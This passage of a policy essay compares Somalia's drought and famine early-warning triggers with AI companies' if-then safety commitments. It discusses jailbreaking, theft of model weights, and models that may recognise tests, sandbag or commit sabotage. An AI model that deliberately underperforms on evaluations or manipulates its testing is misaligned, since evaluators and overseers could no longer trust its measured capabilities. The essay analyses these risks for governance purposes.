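The next drought lasted five failed rainy seasons in a row, from late 2020 to late 2022. The UN's emergency fund made early payments in 2020 and 2021, and the Somali government declared a drought emergency in November 2021. In April 2022 UN agencies warned publicly of a risk of famine. By then donors had funded only 4.4 per cent of that year's appeal of nearly $1.5 billion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had just pushed up grain prices and drawn away much of the donors' attention.

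In May 2022, Oxfam and Save the Children published *Dangerous delay 2*, a sequel to *A Dangerous Delay*, which they had written after the 2011 famine. In the sequel, Farr, Finnegan and colleagues (2022) noted that leaders in the region had promised after 2011 to end drought emergencies by 2022. They called the commitment to anticipatory action "half-hearted" and judged that the response was again too late and too small.

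The timing of the funding supports that judgement, but the charities' most widely reported figure is less well supported. They said hunger was probably killing one person every 48 seconds across Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia, or 1,800 a day. The later estimate for Somalia comes to about 118 deaths a day in 2022, and Somalia had about a quarter of the three countries' severely hungry people. If the death rate was similar in Ethiopia and Kenya, the charities' figure was several times too high.

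Large sums began to arrive in the summer of 2022, mostly from the United States. On 5 September the Famine Review Committee projected that Famine would occur in parts of Baidoa and Burhakaba districts, in Bay region, between October and December. This was much stronger than a warning of risk, because Famine was now the expected outcome. In December the IPC found that Famine had not occurred. It projected Famine again for April to June 2023, but it did not occur then either.

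Aid was one of the main reasons. WFP reached more than four million people a month during the response, according to Xinhua's *WFP warns of critical funding shortfalls as climate risks surge in Somalia* (2026). The rains of early 2023 were also better than forecasters had feared. The projections themselves may account for some of the error, since analysts tend to expect hunger in Somalia to last longer than it does.

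### Is avoiding a declaration a success?

In March 2023 Somalia's health ministry, the World Health Organization and UNICEF released an estimate that the drought had caused 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, about half of them among children under five. Researchers in London had produced the estimate with a statistical model. It was nearly as high as the death toll for the whole crisis of 2017–18.

UN officials said that aid agencies and Somali communities had held off a famine, at least for the time being. This was an achievement because far fewer people died than in the 2011 famine, even though the drought was worse, with five failed seasons instead of two.

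The absence of a famine declaration is a poor measure of success, because many people can die across a country without any one area crossing the famine threshold. In a population of about 17 million, 43,000 deaths in a year add only 0.07 per 10,000 people per day to the national death rate, and the threshold is 2. The deaths were concentrated in places such as Bay and Bakool, but even there the surveys did not show all three conditions for Famine.

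Declaring a famine had also become a political matter. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud was wary of a declaration, partly because he feared it would frighten off investors and disrupt development. Some aid workers wanted one because they remembered how much money the 2011 declaration had raised. Their position assumed that donors still needed a declaration to give more. In 2022 donors greatly increased their funding without one, an improvement on 2011, but they still waited until hunger was severe.

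### 2025–26: a drought during the aid cuts

In October 2025, FEWS NET, which had been suspended earlier in the year, warned of another drought. Its report *Below-average deyr rains to drive Emergency amid humanitarian funding cuts* (2025) forecast that La Niña would reduce the October–December rains after poor seasons in the centre and north. The rains failed, and 6.5 million people were soon in Crisis or worse on the IPC scale, two million of them in Emergency.

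Aid shrank as the drought spread. ReliefWeb's *Monthly Humanitarian Update* (2025) projected that the number of people receiving food aid would fall from 1.1 million in August to 350,000 in November. WFP helped 442,000 people that November, still far below the August total. Some agencies cut their cash payments to 70 per cent of the cost of a basic food basket and shortened assistance from six months to three, according to ReliefWeb.

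Donors were slow to fund a smaller appeal by the Red Cross, which sought 25 million Swiss francs on 2 October 2025 to help 450,000 people. Seven weeks later, the appeal had raised 8 per cent of the money, according to IFRC's *Somalia| Complex Emergency* (2025).

The UN then reduced its appeal. It had asked for $1.4 billion in 2025 and received $397 million. For 2026 it asked for $852 million to help 2.4 million people, fewer than half of those in need. UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric attributed the reduction to "constrained resources, not reduced humanitarian needs", according to Africanews (2026).

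The smaller appeal in 2026 makes the funding percentages misleading. In late November 2025, donors had funded 23.4 per cent of that year's plan, or about $330 million. A year later they had funded 36 per cent of the new plan, but that was only $306 million, which would have been 22 per cent of the 2025 appeal. Agencies had also kept their 2011 appeal low, but in 2026 the UN publicly explained why its figure was low.

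By the Gu rains of spring 2026, donors had funded 15 per cent of the appeal, according to Dawan Africa. In April analysts warned of a risk of Famine in Burhakaba. On 14 June the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, released $10 million from CERF, saying that "the window to prevent famine is short". Xinhua's *UN releases 10-mln-USD humanitarian aid to Somalia* (2026) reports that the money was meant to reach 640,000 people, or about $16 each. The UN grants of February 2011 came to just under $15 for each person in need, not adjusted for inflation.

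Conditions in Burhakaba had improved by September. FAO's *Hunger and malnutrition crises persist in Somalia* attributes this to the Gu rains and increased aid in the district. How much each contributed is unknown, but agencies had concentrated their aid on the place named in the warning before anyone could classify a famine there.

### The Baidoa warning

On 23 September 2026 the IPC published a new warning, this time about displaced people around Baidoa. It expected 5.4 million Somalis to be in Crisis or worse from October to December. In its most likely scenario, nearly 26,000 displaced people in Baidoa would be in Phase 5, but that would be too few to classify the whole area as in Famine. The IPC saw a risk of Famine only in a plausible worst case, in which El Niño caused more severe flooding and drove more people from their homes.

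OCHA warned that the flooding could affect up to 3.4 million people and match or exceed the floods of 1997 and 2023, the two worst on record in Somalia. It would have struck a country where at least 380 health facilities had closed or cut services for lack of money.

The analysts' evidence about hunger in Baidoa was older, dating from April, and they planned a new assessment for October to check the risk. FEWS NET had stopped reporting on Somalia in August, so donors also lacked its independent projection.

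On 25 November the IPC withdrew the warning. The severe flooding had not come and was unlikely before the end of the year, according to allAfrica's *Famine Risk Decreases in Baidoa* (2026). The IPC kept the displaced people in Emergency based on new evidence about food, malnutrition, deaths and displacement, and the national estimate fell only slightly, to 5.3 million.

### What donors paid for in between

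When the warning was published, donors had given $262 million to the 2026 appeal. *UN Concerned the Humanitarian Situation in Somalia Could Worsen* (Ali, 2026) gives the total on 25 November as $306 million. Donors therefore added $44 million in nine weeks, or about $700,000 a day, down from about $1 million a day between January and the warning. In the month after the 2011 famine declaration, they gave about $10 million a day.

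The UN's records can lag behind donors' decisions, so the true increase may have been larger. But the grants announced in those weeks were small compared with the $590 million still missing in September:

- On 2 October CERF released $150 million for 12 crises, including Somalia. An equal split would have given Somalia $12.5 million (Xinhua's *UN allocates 160 mln USD for humanitarian aid* (2026) also lists $10 million for people with disabilities across all 12).
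- On 21 October the UN released more than $50 million for countries threatened by El Niño. Fletcher said the next two weeks were critical for getting help to people before severe weather struck, as Arete News' *U.N. releases $50M as extreme El Niño threatens 50M with hunger* (2026) reports.
- On 6 November the European Union gave Somalia €6 million for evacuation sites, emergency cash, and health and nutrition services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU offers €13.5m to mitigate El Niño's looming threat to Africa* (2026).

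CERF's payment of 2 October was for crises that were already short of money. The El Niño funding was early action, because the UN and the EU released it before the severe weather it was meant for. The UN had prepared for its share well in advance. In allAfrica's *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026), published in July, Fletcher said that CERF was ready to spend up to $100 million on El Niño. But the EU's grant came more than a month into the rainy season, and cash or evacuation sites would have been most useful at the start of the season.

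Ordinary food aid was in much worse condition. At the end of September, WFP expected to help fewer than 5 per cent of the nearly 1.5 million people in Emergency from October, or fewer than 75,000 people. It also expected its money for treating malnutrition to run out within days. Agencies had planned to help 2.4 million people but reached about 920,000 from January to October. At least 233 nutrition centres had closed by late November, according to the Turkish news site Haberler (2026).

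Fighting between clans, military offensives and other obstacles also kept aid agencies from reaching people. But in August, Jan Egeland, head of the Norwegian Refugee Council, had put the shortage of money first. He said aid agencies knew the next shock was coming, and added: "What we don't have is the funding to act on it" (allAfrica).

### Why the warning was not false

The IPC warned that Famine could follow in Baidoa if severe flooding came. The flooding did not come, but a sceptical donor could mistake the warning for an unconditional prediction and conclude that forecasters had exaggerated again.

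A conditional warning combines two estimates, the chance that the condition occurs and the chance of Famine if it does. Suppose analysts had put the chance of severe flooding at 30 per cent and the chance of Famine after such flooding at 40 per cent. The overall chance of Famine would have been 12 per cent (0.3 × 0.4). If they issued 20 such warnings and their figures were right, Famine would follow only two or three times, but the other 17 or 18 warnings would still have been correct. Once the flooding became unlikely, the overall risk fell sharply and the analysts were right to withdraw the warning.

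The dry weeks of October and November are therefore no evidence about what a severe flood would have done to the camps. The IPC would have been shown wrong about that only if the flood had come without causing Famine, and without extra aid that could explain the difference. The claim about the weather is easier to test, but only over many seasons. The *El Niño climate impact outlook* from UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, had called severe flooding credible but not certain, since it would depend on El Niño strengthening at the same time as a particular warming pattern in the Indian Ocean. El Niño did become extremely strong. By October the World Meteorological Organization thought it could be unprecedented, as allAfrica's *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño* (2026) reports, but even a record El Niño did not guarantee a flood.

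The weakness in this defence is that the IPC gave no probability for the flooding or for Famine after it, so nobody can measure how accurate its warnings are. A single season can't disprove a forecast that says only that something bad could happen in a plausible worst case. Donors have some reason to discount such warnings, especially after the worst case has failed to occur several times in a row. If the IPC published even rough probabilities, donors could check over a decade or so whether severe floods occur about as often as analysts expect.

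The FEWS NET alert of March 2011 was also conditional, and that time the worst case occurred. A donor who ignores every conditional warning will usually be right that the worst case won't occur, but will fail to respond to the warning that precedes the next famine like the one in 2011.

A payment can count as a false alarm even when the warning behind it was sound. If a fund had promised to pay for famine prevention whenever the IPC reported a risk of Famine, it would have paid for Baidoa in September. No famine would have followed by the end of November, so the payment would have been a false alarm by the definition used for triggers. Money spent on evacuation sites might have achieved little, but money for food would still have gone to people in Emergency, who needed it whether or not the rivers flooded.

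## Pre-agreed triggers as a model for AI if-then commitments

The IPC's warning about Baidoa described what could happen if the rivers flooded, but nobody had promised to act if they did. In an if-then commitment, an AI company or a government promises to apply specified safeguards or limits if an AI model shows a specified dangerous capability. Karnofsky (2024) explains the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

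Holden Karnofsky helped develop these commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He is not a neutral observer, as he is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI company. He also later led the rewriting of Anthropic's own commitments, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

People can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on a forecast. Those who expect dangerous models next year will expect safeguards next year, while those who think such models will never arrive will expect the commitment to require little more than testing. Donors who disagree about the next rainy season can agree on a drought trigger for the same reason. According to the AI news site Transformer, such commitments closely resemble a policy "blueprint" proposed by several prominent experts, which would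 match possible future conditions to possible government responses.

### A capability, a test, a safeguard and a delay

Karnofsky's main example is advice on making chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make these weapons, and the worry is that an AI model could advise anyone who asked as well as a human expert could.

A tripwire is the capability that sets off the commitment. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

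Testing for this is difficult. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give novices the model and some basic equipment, give a control group everything except the model, and see who succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, because anyone who succeeded would have made a real weapon. Researchers can have participants do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future AI model, to learn where novices most need help. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote.

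Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that does badly on the questions is therefore unlikely to be dangerous in this way, but a good score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards apply once tests suggest the capability is near. This gives a company time to prepare, much as lead time does for an aid agency.

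Once a model reaches the tripwire, the company needs two safeguards. It must reliably prevent users from getting the dangerous advice, even by "jailbreaking" the model, which means finding wording that gets around its training to refuse. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who stole them could run a copy and remove the refusals. A company that can't provide both safeguards must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the first warning signs appeared.

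An AI if-then commitment relies on a company's duty to hold back, where a drought framework relies on money. CERF can commit a sum before the season starts, and an agency can see whether the money is there. An AI company can't set aside a pause in advance, so outsiders have to trust that it will stop.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind by September 2024, and 16 companies had said they would have one by early 2025. The frameworks differed in how firmly they tied a capability to a response.

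Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, listed critical capability levels and possible safeguards but did not match safeguards to levels. The company would choose safeguards case by case, and planned to match the two lists in a later version. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it could respond without stopping either one.

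OpenAI's first framework was stricter as written. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two. OpenAI said a model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create new ways. The revised framework covered cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, among other areas. OpenAI promised not to deploy such models until it had built safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

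OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Karnofsky's view that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents offers some support for this change. But the change meant that a very persuasive model would no longer trigger a pause.

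*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the new version, objects that OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. This is similar to a drought fund setting a trigger without planning what to do when it is met.

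This gap mattered more once OpenAI had a model that might be at that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI was acting on a possibility, as donors would have been if they had responded to FEWS NET in March 2011.

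### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

The closest parallel to paying on a forecast is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply stricter safeguards before it had established that any model required them. The company's policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons.

In October 2024, seven months earlier, Anthropic had published an outline of the safeguards it planned to use. The company would control who had access to what, screen questions and answers in real time, check conversations again afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. The outline was not binding, but it meant engineers were already working on the safeguards when the company needed them. In 2011 most aid agencies working in Somalia had no such plan.

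The company had also shifted the burden of proof. Under the October 2024 version, staff had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If they couldn't, the stricter safeguards applied, even if nobody could show that the model was dangerous. In March 2011, by contrast, an official who wanted to release money had to show that a crisis was coming.

The evidence was still unclear nine months after the decision. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A large trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic had supported, also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Somalia's mortality surveys similarly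 lagged behind events.

If Anthropic had waited for proof, it might still have been waiting when it wrote that account. According to the account, the safeguards were a burden the company could reasonably bear, and the policy led staff to build better screening. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible, because a large organisation is more likely to finish difficult work when a launch depends on it.

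One limitation of the decision was that Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the company made the standard easier to meet just as it was about to apply it. A donor who relaxed the terms of a drought trigger at that point would attract suspicion.

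The decision also failed to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and other companies, but found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak. FEWS NET had the same problem when it called famine "possible". A visible accident that people treat as a "warning shot" might get governments to act faster, but, like the famine declaration, it would do so by showing them harm that had already happened.

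### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force at the time of the ASL-3 decision, described the company's commitment as one "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that language.

Anthropic gave three main reasons: its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. A RAND report had found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

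The promise to pause had always allowed exceptions. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky had suggested such "escape clauses" in 2024, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Williams and Freund note that this exception was in a footnote, and that many people had taken the promise to be binding.

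Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| If AI systems can… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
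| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that they won't do so |
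| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Pursue ambitious security projects, log AI development and test how models behave | Make a strong argument covering users, thieves, employees and the AI itself |

The second and third columns differ most in the last row, where the risks may also be greatest. Anthropic offers specific work for that row but says it can't guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

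Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that reaches the last threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither situation includes a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it fears such a race, which is also when a promise to stop would be hardest to keep. The policy says the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

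### A threshold that moved

The threshold for automated research has changed the most. In an earlier version, a model crossed this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the rewritten policy left the threshold out.

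Anthropic could hardly have drafted the new policy in two weeks, and it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. But the episode shows how a company can avoid reaching a threshold by replacing it. The equivalent in a drought framework would be removing the hunger trigger as projections approached it.

Under the July version, a model crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, a measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows 9-fold in a year, so fitting two years of progress into one would mean 81-fold growth.

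Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, but AI brings it back to ninefold. One year of progress with AI then equals two years without it (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace is no faster than before. It reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration. The choice resembles Checchi and Robinson's problem with the baseline death rate, since analysts can miss a large effect if they compare events with the wrong alternative.

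### Is a promise that can be rewritten worth having?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) treats the rewrite of the policy as a matter of trust. He argues that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including the one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. This is the most damaging objection to voluntary if-then commitments in general, because deciding in advance is meant to bind people who will later be under pressure, and it can't bind a company that is able to change the rule when the pressure comes.

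Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. A pause would also have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less attention.

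They came to see it more favourably after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they already thought unlikely, or kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk. They preferred a company that openly said what it would not do. They also argue that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have had such serious consequences for the company.

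Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it added a published roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models it uses only internally. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has met at least one. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks as effective as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, and it finished on 6 October, almost three months early.

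I find Williams and Freund's argument for honesty convincing, but it supports the new policy more as a source of information than as a commitment. Readers of a risk report may learn that a company is taking a large risk, just as FEWS NET's readers learned in 2011 that southern Somalia was in serious trouble, but the information doesn't oblige anyone to act in either case.

Karnofsky anticipated much of this in his paper. He wrote that voluntary commitments alone would probably not keep risks low, and that companies would eventually need stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. He also acknowledged two opposite objections. People who think the danger is huge and close will find any tripwire too lenient, because no test can completely rule out a capability. Others think nobody can usefully weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a technology before it exists. He responded to uncertainty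 about future risks by arguing that some safeguards, such as protecting model weights, are useful against many dangers. Aid agencies make the same argument for "no regret" measures such as repairing wells.

### What the law adds

According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have started to require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that companies are expected to provide "Safety and Security Reports" under the EU code.

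A duty to have a framework makes it harder for a company to abandon the whole exercise, but it is a weaker requirement than a duty to stop at a particular capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since proposed legislation that would go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and placing outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI, and slow the development of the most advanced models.

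### The two systems part by part

The comparison in this table is an analogy. The facts come from the companies' policies and the record of anticipatory action, but the correspondence between the parts is an inference.

| | Anticipatory action for drought | If-then commitments on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Forecast rain, or the projected share of people going hungry | Test results, trials with people, expert judgement |
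| Threshold | Usually a number, such as 20 per cent of people in Phase 3 or worse | Usually a description of an ability |
| Who measures | Mostly forecasters and UN-led partnerships | Mostly the company that built the model |
| Who pays | Donors, who set money aside beforehand | The company, in staff time, computing and lost sales |
| Who can override | The UN's relief chief and, in practice, national governments | The company's leaders, and its board by changing the policy |
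| Cost of a false alarm | Money goes to people who need it less than others do | Harmless requests blocked, or months of development lost |

Projecting hunger and judging an AI model's abilities both require experts to weigh incomplete evidence. Even Somalia's trigger, which looked precise, depended on an uncertain population estimate.

An AI threshold is harder to check, however. When a projection is 22 per cent and the trigger is 20, an outsider can dispute only the projection. To check whether a model can "significantly help" someone make a weapon, the outsider has to judge both the evidence and what the phrase means. More precise thresholds don't always solve the problem. Anthropic began with specified tests but dropped them in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because the best tests changed so often.

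Anthropic also gave up a numerical buffer. Its first policy called for tests that would give warning while a model could still be scaled up sixfold before becoming dangerous. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and it concluded that the science could not yet support a precise figure.

Overrides can favour caution as well as delay, as CERF's exceptional payment to Somalia did in 2020. Anthropic likewise says it can pause even when its policy doesn't require it. Overrides are worrying when they let someone avoid a burden.

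The cost of a false alarm depends on the response. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and that either a set of safeguards or a long pause would prevent it. Under the cost-loss rule, safeguards costing $100 million are worth adopting once the probability of catastrophe passes 0.1 per cent, while a pause costing $5 billion is worth adopting only above 5 per cent. This difference may be why Anthropic could apply ASL-3 under uncertainty but would not keep an open-ended promise to pause.

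The company also bears only part of the harm. If its share is a tenth of the $100 billion, its own thresholds rise to 1 per cent for the safeguards and 50 per cent for the pause. At any probability between 5 and 50 per cent, a pause would be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

### No past seasons to test on

Droughts recur, so an aid agency can test a proposed trigger against past seasons. Even a short record can expose a bad rule before anyone relies on it. Nobody can test an AI tripwire this way, because no earlier generation of models reached the capability, so there is no record of what followed.

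A dry season also ends, and the payout for it costs a fixed amount, so the fund can start again the next year. But once an AI model can give dangerous advice, later models probably can too, so the safeguards become a permanent expense. If no attack happens, the company can't easily tell whether the safeguards prevented one or nobody was going to try. A donor has the same difficulty when early aid seems to have averted a famine.

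Measuring an AI model can also change the result, whereas a rain gauge doesn't change how much rain falls. A model may score well on a test because similar questions were in its training data, or badly because the testers didn't know how to get its best performance. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for doing this, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

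Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI has listed "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, as a research topic, and Anthropic's current policy mentions AI that may be able to detect and manipulate testing. People can manipulate famine data too, but a drought does not change in response to being measured.

### Who gains when a trigger is met

An aid agency receives money when its trigger is met, whereas an AI company has to spend money or delay a product, so they have incentives to misjudge the evidence in opposite directions. Donors suspect agencies of exaggerating need, while outsiders should worry more that an AI company will wrongly conclude that its model is just short of the threshold.

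Famine monitors can also benefit from the payouts they help trigger. FAO runs FSNAU, whose projections helped activate Somalia's trigger, and FAO received $2.3 million from the 2020 payout. But FEWS NET made separate projections, and several governments and agencies had to accept the IPC's figures. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports and decide whether the company can go ahead.

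The company has added some checks on them. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The policy requires an outside review only when a model reaches the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, although the Trust can ask for a review at other times. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They may see problems that a reader of the published reports would miss, but they don't decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

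### When rivals don't stop

AI companies wait for one another to act, as donors did in 2011, but they do so because they are competing. A donor that acted alone lost only the money it gave and still fed some people, whereas a company that pauses alone may lose its lead while its rivals build the same dangerous model.

This weakens the case for a pause even for someone who cares only about the public. If the $5 billion pause prevents only a tenth of the expected harm because rivals continue, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it rises from 5 to 50 per cent. For the company that bears a tenth of the harm, the pause would cost more than it saved even if the catastrophe were certain. A promise to pause is unlikely to last long under those conditions unless a law or an agreement also binds the rivals.

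Companies can also use the argument as an excuse, since every company can point to a less careful one. A pause may also have effects that the argument leaves out, such as persuading governments that the danger is real.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than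 a few months apart.

So a company in a close race can slow down without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. That is only one morning's trading, and Amodei announced other things at the same time, but it is some evidence that investors don't always punish a delay.

Anthropic delayed because it wanted a higher standard than it had, not because of a pre-agreed trigger. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Like CERF's recent payments to Somalia, the delay may have been a good decision, but outsiders can't tell from it what will happen next time.

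Amodei also proposes a rule that would be easier to check. After a company builds a significantly more powerful model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help develop the next one. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "significantly more powerful", but anyone with access to the company's records could count the days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.
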